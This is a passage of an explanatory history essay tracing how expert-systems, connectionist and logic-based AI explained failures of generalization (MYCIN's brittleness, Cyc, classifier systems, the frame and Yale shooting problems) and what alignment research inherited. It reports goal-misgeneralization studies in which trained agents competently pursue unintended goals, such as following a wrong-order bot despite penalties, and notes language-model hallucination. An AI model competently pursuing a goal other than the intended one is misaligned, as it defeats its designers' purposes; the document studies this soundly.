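# How Earlier AI Explained Failures of Generalization, and What AI Alignment Took from Those Explanations

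## Generalization, three periods of AI, and what counts as inheritance

Generalization is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to perform as intended on cases that nobody used in building or training it. Many systems lack it, and since the 1960s researchers and their critics have offered competing reasons: missing common sense, the wrong kind of architecture, rules that fit the examples too closely, and examples that do not match the world. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, has added another failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing agent that was trained to reach a coin but later ran past it to the end of the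 level. Judging how much of this idea alignment researchers took from earlier AI requires some vocabulary, a short chronology and a standard of evidence.

### What it means to generalize

Someone who learns to drive in one French town has generalized if she can also drive on streets in that town where she never practiced. An icy mountain road is a harder test because it differs in kind from anything in her lessons, and she may skid. In Britain she may fail in a different way, by steering, signaling and braking well but driving on the right, as she learned to do in France.

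Her case separates three questions that discussions of AI often treat as one: whether the system handles new cases of the same kind, whether it handles cases of a new kind, and, if it fails, whether it is incompetent or is competently doing the wrong thing.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases is an old concern. In 1962, Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first artificial neural networks, described a test of "pure generalization". The experimenter shows the network examples of a class, then a new member that activates none of the sensory elements the earlier examples activated. Rosenblatt reported that his simplest networks could not generalize in this way, though they did respectably when the new pattern was nearly identical to one they had already been shown.

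Because the definition includes the words "as intended", whether a system has generalized depends on what somebody wanted from it as well as on what it does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, raised this problem in the late 1980s in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. A network is supposed to treat new inputs "of the same type" as it treated the old ones, and the designer has one definition of that type in mind. When the network gives an unexpected answer, they observe, one can call that a failure to generalize, but one could equally well conclude that the network had followed a different definition all along and that the unexpected answer only revealed the difference. They compare this to the "continue this sequence" puzzles in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer and work only because most people share a sense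 of which answer is reasonable.

### Training, testing and reward

Training data are the examples a learning system learns from. Test data are examples that its makers hold back and use afterwards to measure how well it learned. Both usually come from the same source, so a test score measures how well the system handles new cases of the same kind, not how well it handles new kinds of cases. Researchers call a case out of distribution when it comes from a different source or range of situations than the training cases. Such cases are hard to avoid because, as Langosco and colleagues note, in many applications it isn't feasible to collect data that match what the system will meet in use.

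In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment. The reward is a number that scores what happens, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent might observe. People then deploy the policy, and reward no longer corrects it unless training continues.

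*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses these terms to describe two different failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start. Visiting the correct next sphere earned reward, and visiting a wrong one reduced its reward. In training the agent often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, in which a system becomes incompetent in a new situation. The researchers then restored the view and swapped the partner for a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent skillfully followed this bot around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. The researchers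 had hoped that it would follow for a step or two, notice the penalties and start to explore.

The follower's skill made its failure worse. It ran up a large negative total, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The reward was not at fault, since it had always favored only the correct order. An error in the stated goal or reward is a separate problem, called misspecification. It is easy to confuse with this kind of failure because both can end with a capable system doing something its designers did not want.

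The distinction also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But the paper explains that if the agent's learned estimate of reward is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. In practice, the two failures are harder to separate than in the spheres example. A wrong goal often leads to a loss of capability too, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that observers often find it hard to tell which failure they are seeing.

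### Rules, networks and statistics

Most of the earlier explanations come from three approaches to AI. One is expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s and apply rules that people write by hand from specialists' knowledge. A typical expert system has a store of if-then rules and a separate program that chains them into conclusions. DENDRAL, usually counted as the first, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. MYCIN used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections. XCON configured orders for VAX computers, reducing the time for a job from up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build DENDRAL, summed up the guiding idea as "in the knowledge lies the power." Such a system has no training data in the sense above. A fresh case is one that the rule writers did not work through, and the outcome depends on whether their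 rules happen to cover it.

Connectionism seeks intelligent behavior in networks of simple units, loosely modeled on neurons, whose connections have adjustable strengths. Training changes these strengths until the network gives the right outputs for the examples, without anyone writing rules for it. Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to sort simple patterns this way in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a mathematical analysis of perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. They showed that such a machine would need an impractically large number of components to do some tasks, such as determining whether the number of active points in an image was odd or even. Their proofs did not extend to networks with more layers, but many researchers took them as evidence against the whole approach, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups remained.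 Connectionism revived in the mid-1980s with back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the central book of the revival, sold 6,000 copies on its first day, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus. Deep learning, which became prominent around 2012, trains much larger networks on the same principle.

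Statistical learning theory grew from work that the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published around 1970, and it dominated machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s. In this theory, a learner picks from a set of candidate rules one that makes few errors on the training data. Whether this guarantees few errors on fresh cases depends on how rich the set is relative to the number of examples, because a set rich enough to fit anything will also fit accidental patterns. The standard guarantees are precise, but they assume that the fresh cases come from the same source as the training data. Without further assumptions, they don't cover cases of a new kind.

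The three periods overlapped more than their dates suggest. Work with symbols and work with networks both began in the 1950s, and in the 1960s Minsky and Papert's laboratory competed with the perceptron projects for funding. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published before expert systems had any commercial success, and networks returned while companies were still buying expert systems. The members of these camps argued with one another, and much of what they wrote about failure was about their rivals. Hubert Dreyfus took part in the dispute himself. He had predicted trouble for symbolic AI since the 1960s, and the history he wrote with his brother favors Rosenblatt. But the brothers also criticized networks. They argued that a designer who builds in which generalizations a network may make gives it the designer's own intelligence for one context and no common sense for others, and they thought that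 neural network research might be "getting a deserved chance to fail".

### Three grades of evidence for inheritance

A resemblance between an old passage and a new one does not show that the first influenced the second. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, recalls a dispute over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek traced it to the bills of rights of the American states, citing similar passages in each. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy replied with parallels from the philosophers of the French Enlightenment, especially Rousseau. Comparing texts could not settle who had drawn on whom. Later researchers treat the Declaration as the product of many compromises.

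The historian Quentin Skinner proposed a much stricter standard, which Carvalho reports. An earlier author influenced a later one only if the later author is known to have studied the earlier one's work, their doctrines truly match, the later author could not have found the doctrine anywhere else, and chance or independent thought is a very unlikely explanation. Hardly anything meets this standard. Skinner named no case that does, and he thought even the familiar claim that Hobbes influenced Locke fails. In the history of AI, the same argument may appear in a textbook, a lecture and a dozen papers, so requiring a single possible source would rule out nearly everything, and a graded scale is more useful.

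The highest grade is documented borrowing, in which the later text cites or names the earlier idea. Shah and colleagues, for example, count a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system contains any representation of the goal. They credit the inspiration to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a result in learning theory that, roughly, no learning method succeeds on every possible problem. They take the theorem from a 2014 textbook and use it as the basis of an objection, which they then answer. A citation proves that the writers encountered an idea, but one still has to read the passage to learn how they used it.

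The next grade down is shared reasoning, where the later text uses the same argument without a traceable link to the earlier one. For example, Langosco and colleagues argue that several goals can fit an agent's training situations equally well, and that only a new situation reveals which one the agent learned. This is much like the Dreyfus brothers' remark about the network that had followed a different definition all along. Langosco and colleagues cite no work by either Dreyfus and none of the connectionist literature of the 1980s. They may have reached the argument independently or through intermediaries, and this grade does not distinguish between the two. Independent discovery is fairly common in science; by 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas could list some 150 independent discoveries and inventions.

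The lowest grade is resemblance, where two texts look alike but the mechanism or the argument differs. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly as the tasks got harder. A few years later the mathematician James Lighthill was similarly disappointed with symbolic programs. Both complaints sound like early reports of poor generalization. Lighthill, however, blamed a combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as it stores more knowledge. An agent that runs past its coin isn't short of computing power, so a faster machine would not correct the failure.

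A missing citation is much weaker evidence of whether one work influenced another than a present one. Catherine II of Russia took at least 245 of the 526 articles in her instruction for a new code of laws, published in 1767, from Montesquieu. She admitted in a letter that she had plundered him "without naming him", and Carvalho can speak of influence with confidence because of that letter and the copied passages. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, examined articles in biogeography and found that most of the influence on them also went uncited. The proportion in machine learning may differ, but alignment calls for particular care because many of its ideas circulated in online posts before they reached academic papers. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of concerns related to goal misgeneralization to at least 2016, in posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky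 and Paul Christiano. A search of formal reference lists can miss whatever those writers had read.

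## Brittleness in expert systems

AI researchers of the 1980s called programs "brittle" if they did well on the cases their builders had planned for and badly on others. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gave the word a definition that others soon quoted, and illustrated it with MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford. MYCIN is a good test case because its builders documented it in enough detail for a reader to trace a bad answer to the part of the program that produced it.

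### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Most of its medical knowledge consisted of rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule listed conditions and an action to carry out if those conditions matched the program's record of the case.

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, translates several of the system's rules into English. Rule 037 applies to an organism that the laboratory has not yet identified with certainty. If the organism's gram stain (a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups) is negative, its shape is a rod and it is aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false)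 to +1 (certainly true) that measures the strength of an inference.

Suppose a physician reports the stain and the shape with full confidence but gives "aerobic" a certainty of 0.7. The program takes the lowest certainty among the conditions, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's certainty of 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.56. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the difference between 0.56 and 1, which raises the certainty to 0.78. If the physician doesn't know whether the organism is aerobic, the program ignores the rule.

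Some rules use the conclusions of other rules as conditions. Once MYCIN has concluded that an organism is bacteroides, rule 060 ranks five drugs for it, from clindamycin (.99) to carbenicillin (.27). Rule 145 then excludes clindamycin and four other drugs if the patient has meningitis. The rule does not include the medical reason, which is that these drugs pass poorly from the blood into the fluid around the brain.

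MYCIN worked through its rules backward. To recommend a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it searched for rules that could help identify it, checked their conditions, and prompted the physician for any missing facts. The physician replied in single words or standard phrases because the program could not interpret free-form English.

McCarthy began his analysis with the program's ontology, the things its variables can stand for and that it can therefore hold information about. MYCIN's ontology covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy added that even patients were not really part of it. Shortliffe's description qualifies this a little. MYCIN kept a record of type PERSON, with an age, a sex and allergies, and some rules applied to it directly. But PERSON was the only record type that could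 not occur more than once in a consultation. McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience because it never compared two patients.

MYCIN still performed well on the cases it was built for. McCarthy reports that it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

### McCarthy's definition and the cholera case

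McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that expert systems are "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and that they seldom recognize when a problem lies outside their competence. He illustrated each point with an example from MYCIN.

Medical researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after Shortliffe's group had finished MYCIN. A doctor who typed in the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response", and would keep getting it until someone extended the program. This failure illustrates the difficulty of extension, but the doctor could at least see that something had gone wrong.

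The cholera case was more dangerous. When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

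The difference comes from how MYCIN checked its input. For many of the facts it asked about, it had a list of acceptable values. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that its list of organisms had 120 entries. MYCIN's rules linked only 25 of these to evidence, but the program needed to store how sensitive all 120 were to each drug. The new bacterium was not on the list, so MYCIN rejected it. The cholera bacterium evidently was, and that was enough for the program to find a drug. In effect, MYCIN treated a case as within its competence if the organism was on its list.

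MYCIN did not predict the patient's death because it made no prognosis, as McCarthy points out in *Common Sense Knowledge*, the middle part of the lecture. It went straight from the facts about a patient to a treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered what each treatment would do, but the rules recorded only their conclusions. Users could not ask the program when a patient would be ready to go home, or what might go wrong with penicillin. A simple forecast would not have been enough for cholera, because the antibiotic kills the bacteria at the same time as the damaged intestines lose fluid. McCarthy, who had worked for decades on a logic of actions and their effects, called representing such concurrent events a major unsolved problem.

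He also doubted that production rules, the kind MYCIN used, could represent common sense at all. People know that objects often make a noise when they collide, and they use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, or to predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A production rule ties a fact to one procedure, so this fact would need a separate rule for each use.

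One could object that MYCIN only gave advice, and a physician reading it would know that the diarrhea needed treatment too. McCarthy accepted much of this. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he agreed that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and said it was not clear that MYCIN needed any of its own. The experts he had consulted disagreed about whether to sell the program to doctors. Some thought it would be fine if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limitations. MYCIN's builders had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978. McCarthy's concession limits his diagnosis, because a brittle program can be safe if its user can see where it fails, but programs that act without such a user lack that safeguard.

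### Rival explanations and their cures

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's definition at length in *CYC* and added that expert systems also took too much labor to build, because people had to extract the knowledge from experts and enter it piece by piece. This problem was called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, thought brittleness and the bottleneck had the same cause, a shortage of general knowledge.

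Lenat and colleagues argued that when people's expertise runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge. This includes the facts in an encyclopedia, the common sense that its writers take for granted (an object can't be in two places at once), and analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. Expert systems have no such knowledge to fall back on. Lenat and colleagues also expected general knowledge to make further knowledge easier to add. If a program already holds something similar to a new fact, a person can copy the old entry and edit the differences, and a larger store is more likely to contain a close match. They therefore planned to build Cyc, a very large store of everyday knowledge, over the following decade. They admitted that examples of far-flung analogies tend to look contrived, and they proposed to test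 the idea by how Cyc performed once it held enough knowledge.

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described a narrower fault. They observed that programs like MYCIN hold knowledge specialized for one task, but often nothing that specifies the limits of that knowledge. They called MYCIN "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning were short, and noted that it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments help to cure them. On this view, the problem with the cholera advice is that nothing in the program specified when killing the bacteria is sufficient treatment.

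MYCIN's builders also conceded that their rules put every kind of association into the same form, so the program could not separate a causal fact (streptomycin can cause deafness) from a chance one (at one hospital, proportionally more left-handed than right-handed people had caught *E. coli*). The causal fact will hold at the next hospital, but the chance one probably won't, and the program had no way to identify which of its rules would hold somewhere new.

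The thorough cure for brittleness was a "deep" system, which reasons from the principles of its subject. One such program, Sophie, worked out how devices behave and used the same knowledge to find broken parts. But deep systems were too slow for large practical problems, so Bobrow and colleagues recommended choosing narrow tasks carefully and budgeting for constant repair. XCON, which configured computer orders, shows how much work this could involve. It grew from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500, with more than 50 person-years of work. About half of the added rules corrected or refined what it already did, and the other half covered new computer models and new duties, such as planning cable layouts. A good share of the work thus went into cases within the planned scope from the start, which McCarthy's definition barely covers because it emphasizes extension.

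John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, objected to writing the rules by hand. In *Induction* (1986), he and three co-authors promised learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems". Bull and Kovacs open their introduction to *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems* with this passage. Holland's alternative, the classifier system, keeps if-then rules but starts with random ones and improves them by trial and error.

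Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, explains the mechanism. Each condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches anything, so that 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. On each step, every rule that matches the current situation makes a bid:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, specificity is the share of the condition's symbols that are not #, and strength is a running total of credit. The program picks a winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, and carries out the winner's action.

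Many useful actions bring no reward themselves and only set up a later action that does. Holland's method for crediting them, the bucket brigade, is named after lines of people passing water to a fire. Each winning rule gives its bid to the rule that won on the previous step, and the last rule to act receives the reward. Suppose rules A, B and C always fire in that order, each with a strength of 100 and a specificity of 0.5. If β is 0.1, each rule bids 5% of its strength. C receives a reward of 50.

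| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 102.3 | 187.8 |
| After run 3 | 100.1 | 106.5 | 228.4 |

On the first run, only C gains strength. On the second, C's larger bid strengthens B, and on the third, B's larger bid begins to strengthen A. If nothing changes, all three approach a strength of 1,000, at which each gives up exactly the 50 it receives. Meanwhile, a genetic algorithm, a procedure modeled on breeding, recombines pieces of strong rules into new ones and discards weak rules.

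Holland's remedy for brittleness is to combine general and specific rules. A general rule, with many # symbols, matches situations the system has never met, so the system usually has something to try. Where the general rule goes wrong, a more specific one can come to outbid it. *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of Holland's work published after his death in 2015, quotes him on new rules that "wait gracefully in the wings" until something unfamiliar happens.

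Some early evidence supported this. Holland's first system learned a maze faster if it had already learned a smaller one. His fuller design of the 1980s disappointed, and interest waned until Stewart Wilson revived the approach in 1995 with a system that rates rules by how accurately they predict reward. Bull considers Holland's earlier move from accuracy to average payoff perhaps the most significant change between Holland's two designs. A rule that is too general can have a high average payoff and still be wrong in a whole class of cases, so learned rules can have the same fault that Bobrow and colleagues found in handwritten ones.

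Holland's proposal also changes where a system's aims come from. A rule's strength measures how much reward it has led to, not why. Holland meant his systems to go on learning, so that a rule that stopped leading to reward would lose strength. But if people switch the learning off, a strong rule keeps winning whether or not it still serves the purpose they had in mind. *Adaptive Computation* credits the bucket brigade with foreshadowing modern reinforcement learning, which makes Holland a forerunner but doesn't show that the field descended from his work. Bull records one borrowing in the other direction, in 1994, when Wilson adopted a reinforcement learning method of discounting future rewards.

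### What became of Cyc

Of these cures, Cyc had the longest and most expensive trial. A 1995 progress report, also titled *CYC*, describes a person-century of work and about a million handmade axioms. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat; cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't give you two tables. He thought such facts were so obvious that textbooks and encyclopedias were unlikely to print them.

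More knowledge also meant more chances for entries to contradict each other. A reader commenting on the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recalls Lenat describing one such contradiction in a television documentary of the early 1990s. Cyc's entries implied that an electric shaver in a man's hand was part of him, but also that people have no electrical parts. This left it unclear whether a man called Fred was still a person while he shaved. Cyc had detected that something was wrong, which MYCIN could not do with cholera.

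In 2016 a company called Lucid set out to sell Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies from requests in ordinary English. The developers had to add new information to Cyc and build a new interface for the project. After three decades, a new subject still required people to enter knowledge, although the article doesn't report how much.

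Yuxi Liu's long critical history, *Cyc*, puts the system's final size at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by itself from reading and experiment, but Liu concludes that it never did. According to Liu, Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, became financially stable, but its known commercial products did what ordinary expert systems and database tools do. Cycorp was secretive, so it may have had successes that outsiders never saw. Still, Lenat and colleagues had said that Cyc should be judged by its performance, and in forty years no public result met that test.

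### Brittleness in language models

Cyc's failure is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that expert systems lacked everyday knowledge, because large language models, neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text, have since acquired a great deal of it. Any leading model asked how to treat cholera will put fluids first. Lenat believed that a program needed a broad foundation before it could learn much from reading, but language models got their foundation by reading. No encyclopedia prints the obvious facts, but the models could infer them from what people write about other things. Lenat was largely right about what was missing, and Holland was right that machines would have to learn it, though they did not learn it through his classifier systems.

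Difficulty of extension is less of a problem for current AI. MYCIN needed a programmer to add a new disease, but a user can paste a report on one into a language model's input and ask questions about it at once. Current AI is more like expert systems in failing to recognize its limits. MYCIN at least stopped at Legionnaires' disease, because the name wasn't on its list of acceptable words. A language model accepts any words, so it has to have learned when to decline.

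Language models have only partly learned to decline questions they can't answer reliably. They are known for hallucination, the confident statement of something false, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. A false answer can read as smoothly as a true one, so a user who doesn't already know the subject gets little warning, much as MYCIN's advice on cholera looked like its advice on anything else. A model has to distinguish the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't, which is the ability McCarthy found missing in MYCIN. Declining more often isn't enough, since a model that declined every question would never guess but would be useless.

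By Shah and colleagues' standard for attributing goals, one could also say that MYCIN had the wrong goal in the cholera case, because its advice was directed at killing the bacteria when the doctor wanted to save the patient. But MYCIN learned nothing from examples or reward, so any wrong goal it had was one its builders had written into the rules. That makes the case closer to misspecification, and to the difficulty of writing down everything people value, than to goal misgeneralization.

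McCarthy's definition also doesn't fit the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues. The agent's skills carried over to the new situation, and it could observe its penalties, so it didn't lack information. A more sophisticated agent might recognize every gap in its knowledge and still use what it does know for the wrong purpose.

Common sense, as McCarthy understood it, includes knowledge of what other people want. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, he imagined a more capable MYCIN dealing with a patient who refuses an unpleasant medicine until someone persuades him that he needs it. The program would use its knowledge of the patient's wishes to get him to take the medicine. But that aim is already fixed, and a program with a worse aim could use the same knowledge just as effectively.

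## The frame problem in logic

McCarthy meant his logic of actions and their effects to supply the kind of prediction that MYCIN lacked in the cholera case. He wanted a program to store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, prove that some course of action would achieve its goal, and then carry it out. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) worked out a notation for these proofs in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* and found that a program also needed a great many sentences about what its actions would not change. They called this the frame problem.

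### The situation calculus

In their notation, the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as the color of a block or whether it is raining. The term result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s.

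Suppose a robot has two blocks, A and B, side by side on a table. A is red. The programmer writes two effect axioms, which state what actions change:

- After paint(x, c), block x has color c.
- After move(x, y), block x is on block y.

The robot paints A blue and then moves it onto B. The program can prove that A ends up on B, but not that A is still blue. In deductive logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every possible case in which the premises hold, and neither axiom rules out a world where moving a block turns it green.

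The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which specify what each action does not change. One axiom is that a block keeps its color when the robot moves it, and another is that a block keeps its position when the robot paints it. With these axioms, the program can prove that A is blue and on B.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the gap while formalizing a telephone call, in which a caller looks up a number in the directory and dials it. They wrote down seven premises but still could not prove that a conversation would follow, because the premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They added both facts to the premise about looking up numbers, and admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc".

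### The number of frame axioms

Every pairing of an action with a fluent needs an axiom of one kind or the other. With 10 actions and 20 fluents there are 200 pairs. If each action changes 2 fluents, 20 pairs need an effect axiom and the other 180 need a frame axiom. The imbalance gets worse as the domain grows, even if each action still changes only 2 fluents:

| Actions | Fluents | Effect axioms | Frame axioms |
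|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 19,800 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,998,000 |

Some textbook estimates are about twice as high. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at 2 × actions × fluents, because a programmer may need one axiom for a true fact that stays true and another for a false one that stays false.

The number of axioms also makes such a program hard to extend, which was half of what McCarthy later meant by brittleness. An eleventh action would need 2 effect axioms and 18 frame axioms, and the programmer would have to remember all of them. Some of the frame axioms would also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that moving an object changes its color if someone moves it into a pot of paint.

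### Preconditions and indirect effects

The paint pot is one of several difficulties that are easy to confuse with the frame problem. Another term from this group is McCarthy's "qualification problem", the difficulty of stating everything that must be true for an action to work. His best-known example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. It also must not leak or be chained to the dock, and someone can always add another condition. McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed this in their telephone example. The page might be missing from the directory, someone might have inked out the number, the caller might be blind, and they could think of as many further obstacles as they wished.

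The frame problem is in one respect easier than the qualification problem, where nobody could list every precondition for using a rowboat. Once a programmer has fixed the actions and fluents, the number of frame axioms is finite, and a patient person could write all 180.

The ramification problem is about indirect effects. If a third block, C, sits on A and the robot moves A, then C moves too, although the effect axiom for moving covers only A. The frame axiom "moving one block leaves every other block where it was" would then be false. Many versions of the blocks example avoid this by letting the robot move a block only if nothing is on it. That restriction is harder to impose in a kitchen, where a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon left in the cup.

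*Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo, 2011) reports that McCarthy suspected the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. People seem to handle both in the same way, expecting a boat to float and a block to keep its color unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

### Circumscription

Classical logic can't accommodate this habit because it is monotonic, which means that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. If a program reasoning in classical logic has proved that a person can cross the river by boat, it can't withdraw that conclusion when told that the boat has a hole. McCarthy and Hayes sketched an operator called "normally" to get around this, but warned that it might prove useless. Around 1980 several researchers developed full nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

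McCarthy's version was circumscription, which he applied to the frame problem in the mid-1980s. It replaces all the frame axioms with one:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

Under the axiom, if fact f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. A program cannot use the axiom alone, because it cannot prove that a given case is not abnormal. Circumscription therefore adds the assumption that as little as possible is abnormal.

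To make this precise, logicians use models. A model is a complete way the world could be that satisfies all the axioms. It is minimal if removing any of its abnormalities without adding others would violate the axioms. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model. In the painted block example, nothing seems to require the block's color to be abnormal with respect to moving, so one would expect the block to stay blue.

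McCarthy hoped that this would work for a fuller blocks world, in which a robot could paint and move many blocks. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it failed because the axioms had unintended minimal models. Two computer scientists at Yale made the problem famous with a much simpler example.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, imagined a person who is alive at the start (situation S0). Someone loads a gun (leading to S1), waits (S2) and shoots the person (S3). Their theory has four axioms:

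1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting, and the person is dead afterwards.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an action persists through it (the axiom above).

One can reach the desired conclusion, that the person dies, by working forward and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it. Nothing requires being alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so the person is alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by axiom 2. Nothing requires either fact to be abnormal with respect to waiting, so both hold in S2. Axiom 3 then applies, and the person is dead in S3. This model contains a single abnormality.

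But the axioms also allow us to work backward from the end. Suppose we assume that being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shooting. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4, being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. That means the gun became unloaded during the wait, and the person survived.

| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
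|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive, when someone shoots | the gun being loaded, when someone waits |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because the gun is either loaded in S2, which makes the shooting abnormal, or not loaded, which makes the waiting abnormal. Both models therefore have the fewest abnormalities possible, and neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both are minimal. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in both, so the program can prove only that the person is either alive or dead in S3.

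Drew McDermott had helped invent nonmonotonic logic, and he and Hanks found the same flaw in his own system and in the default logic of Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Lifschitz notes that Hanks and McDermott tested a translation of McCarthy's axioms rather than the rule Reiter had proposed for the frame problem in 1980, so they did not show that Reiter's rule would fail.

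The most natural repair is to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This rules out the self-unloading gun, because the gun would have to unload during the wait, before the shooting. Yoav Shoham developed a logic along these lines. But the preference sometimes gives the wrong answer. Hanks and McDermott note that if several years passed before the shot, one might reasonably expect the gun to be unloaded. In another puzzle of the period, someone parks a car and returns later to find it gone. A program that delays abnormalities would conclude that a thief took the car at the last possible moment before the owner returned.

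Hanks and McDermott also had a deeper objection. Circumscription was appealing because one general principle, assuming as little abnormality as possible, would give sensible conclusions about any subject. If people must add a special preference for each subject and justify it separately, then the conclusions come from those preferences, and the logic is only a notation for them. Later versions of circumscription did handle the shooting example correctly. Vo and Foo credit Andrew Baker with a successful one in 1989, but it needed further axioms and a choice of what to minimize that suited the domain.

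### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter offered a solution in ordinary monotonic logic. It drew on earlier proposals, among them Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. Reiter's idea was to organize the axioms by fluent instead of by action, and to write for each fluent F a single axiom that covers every way in which it can change:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

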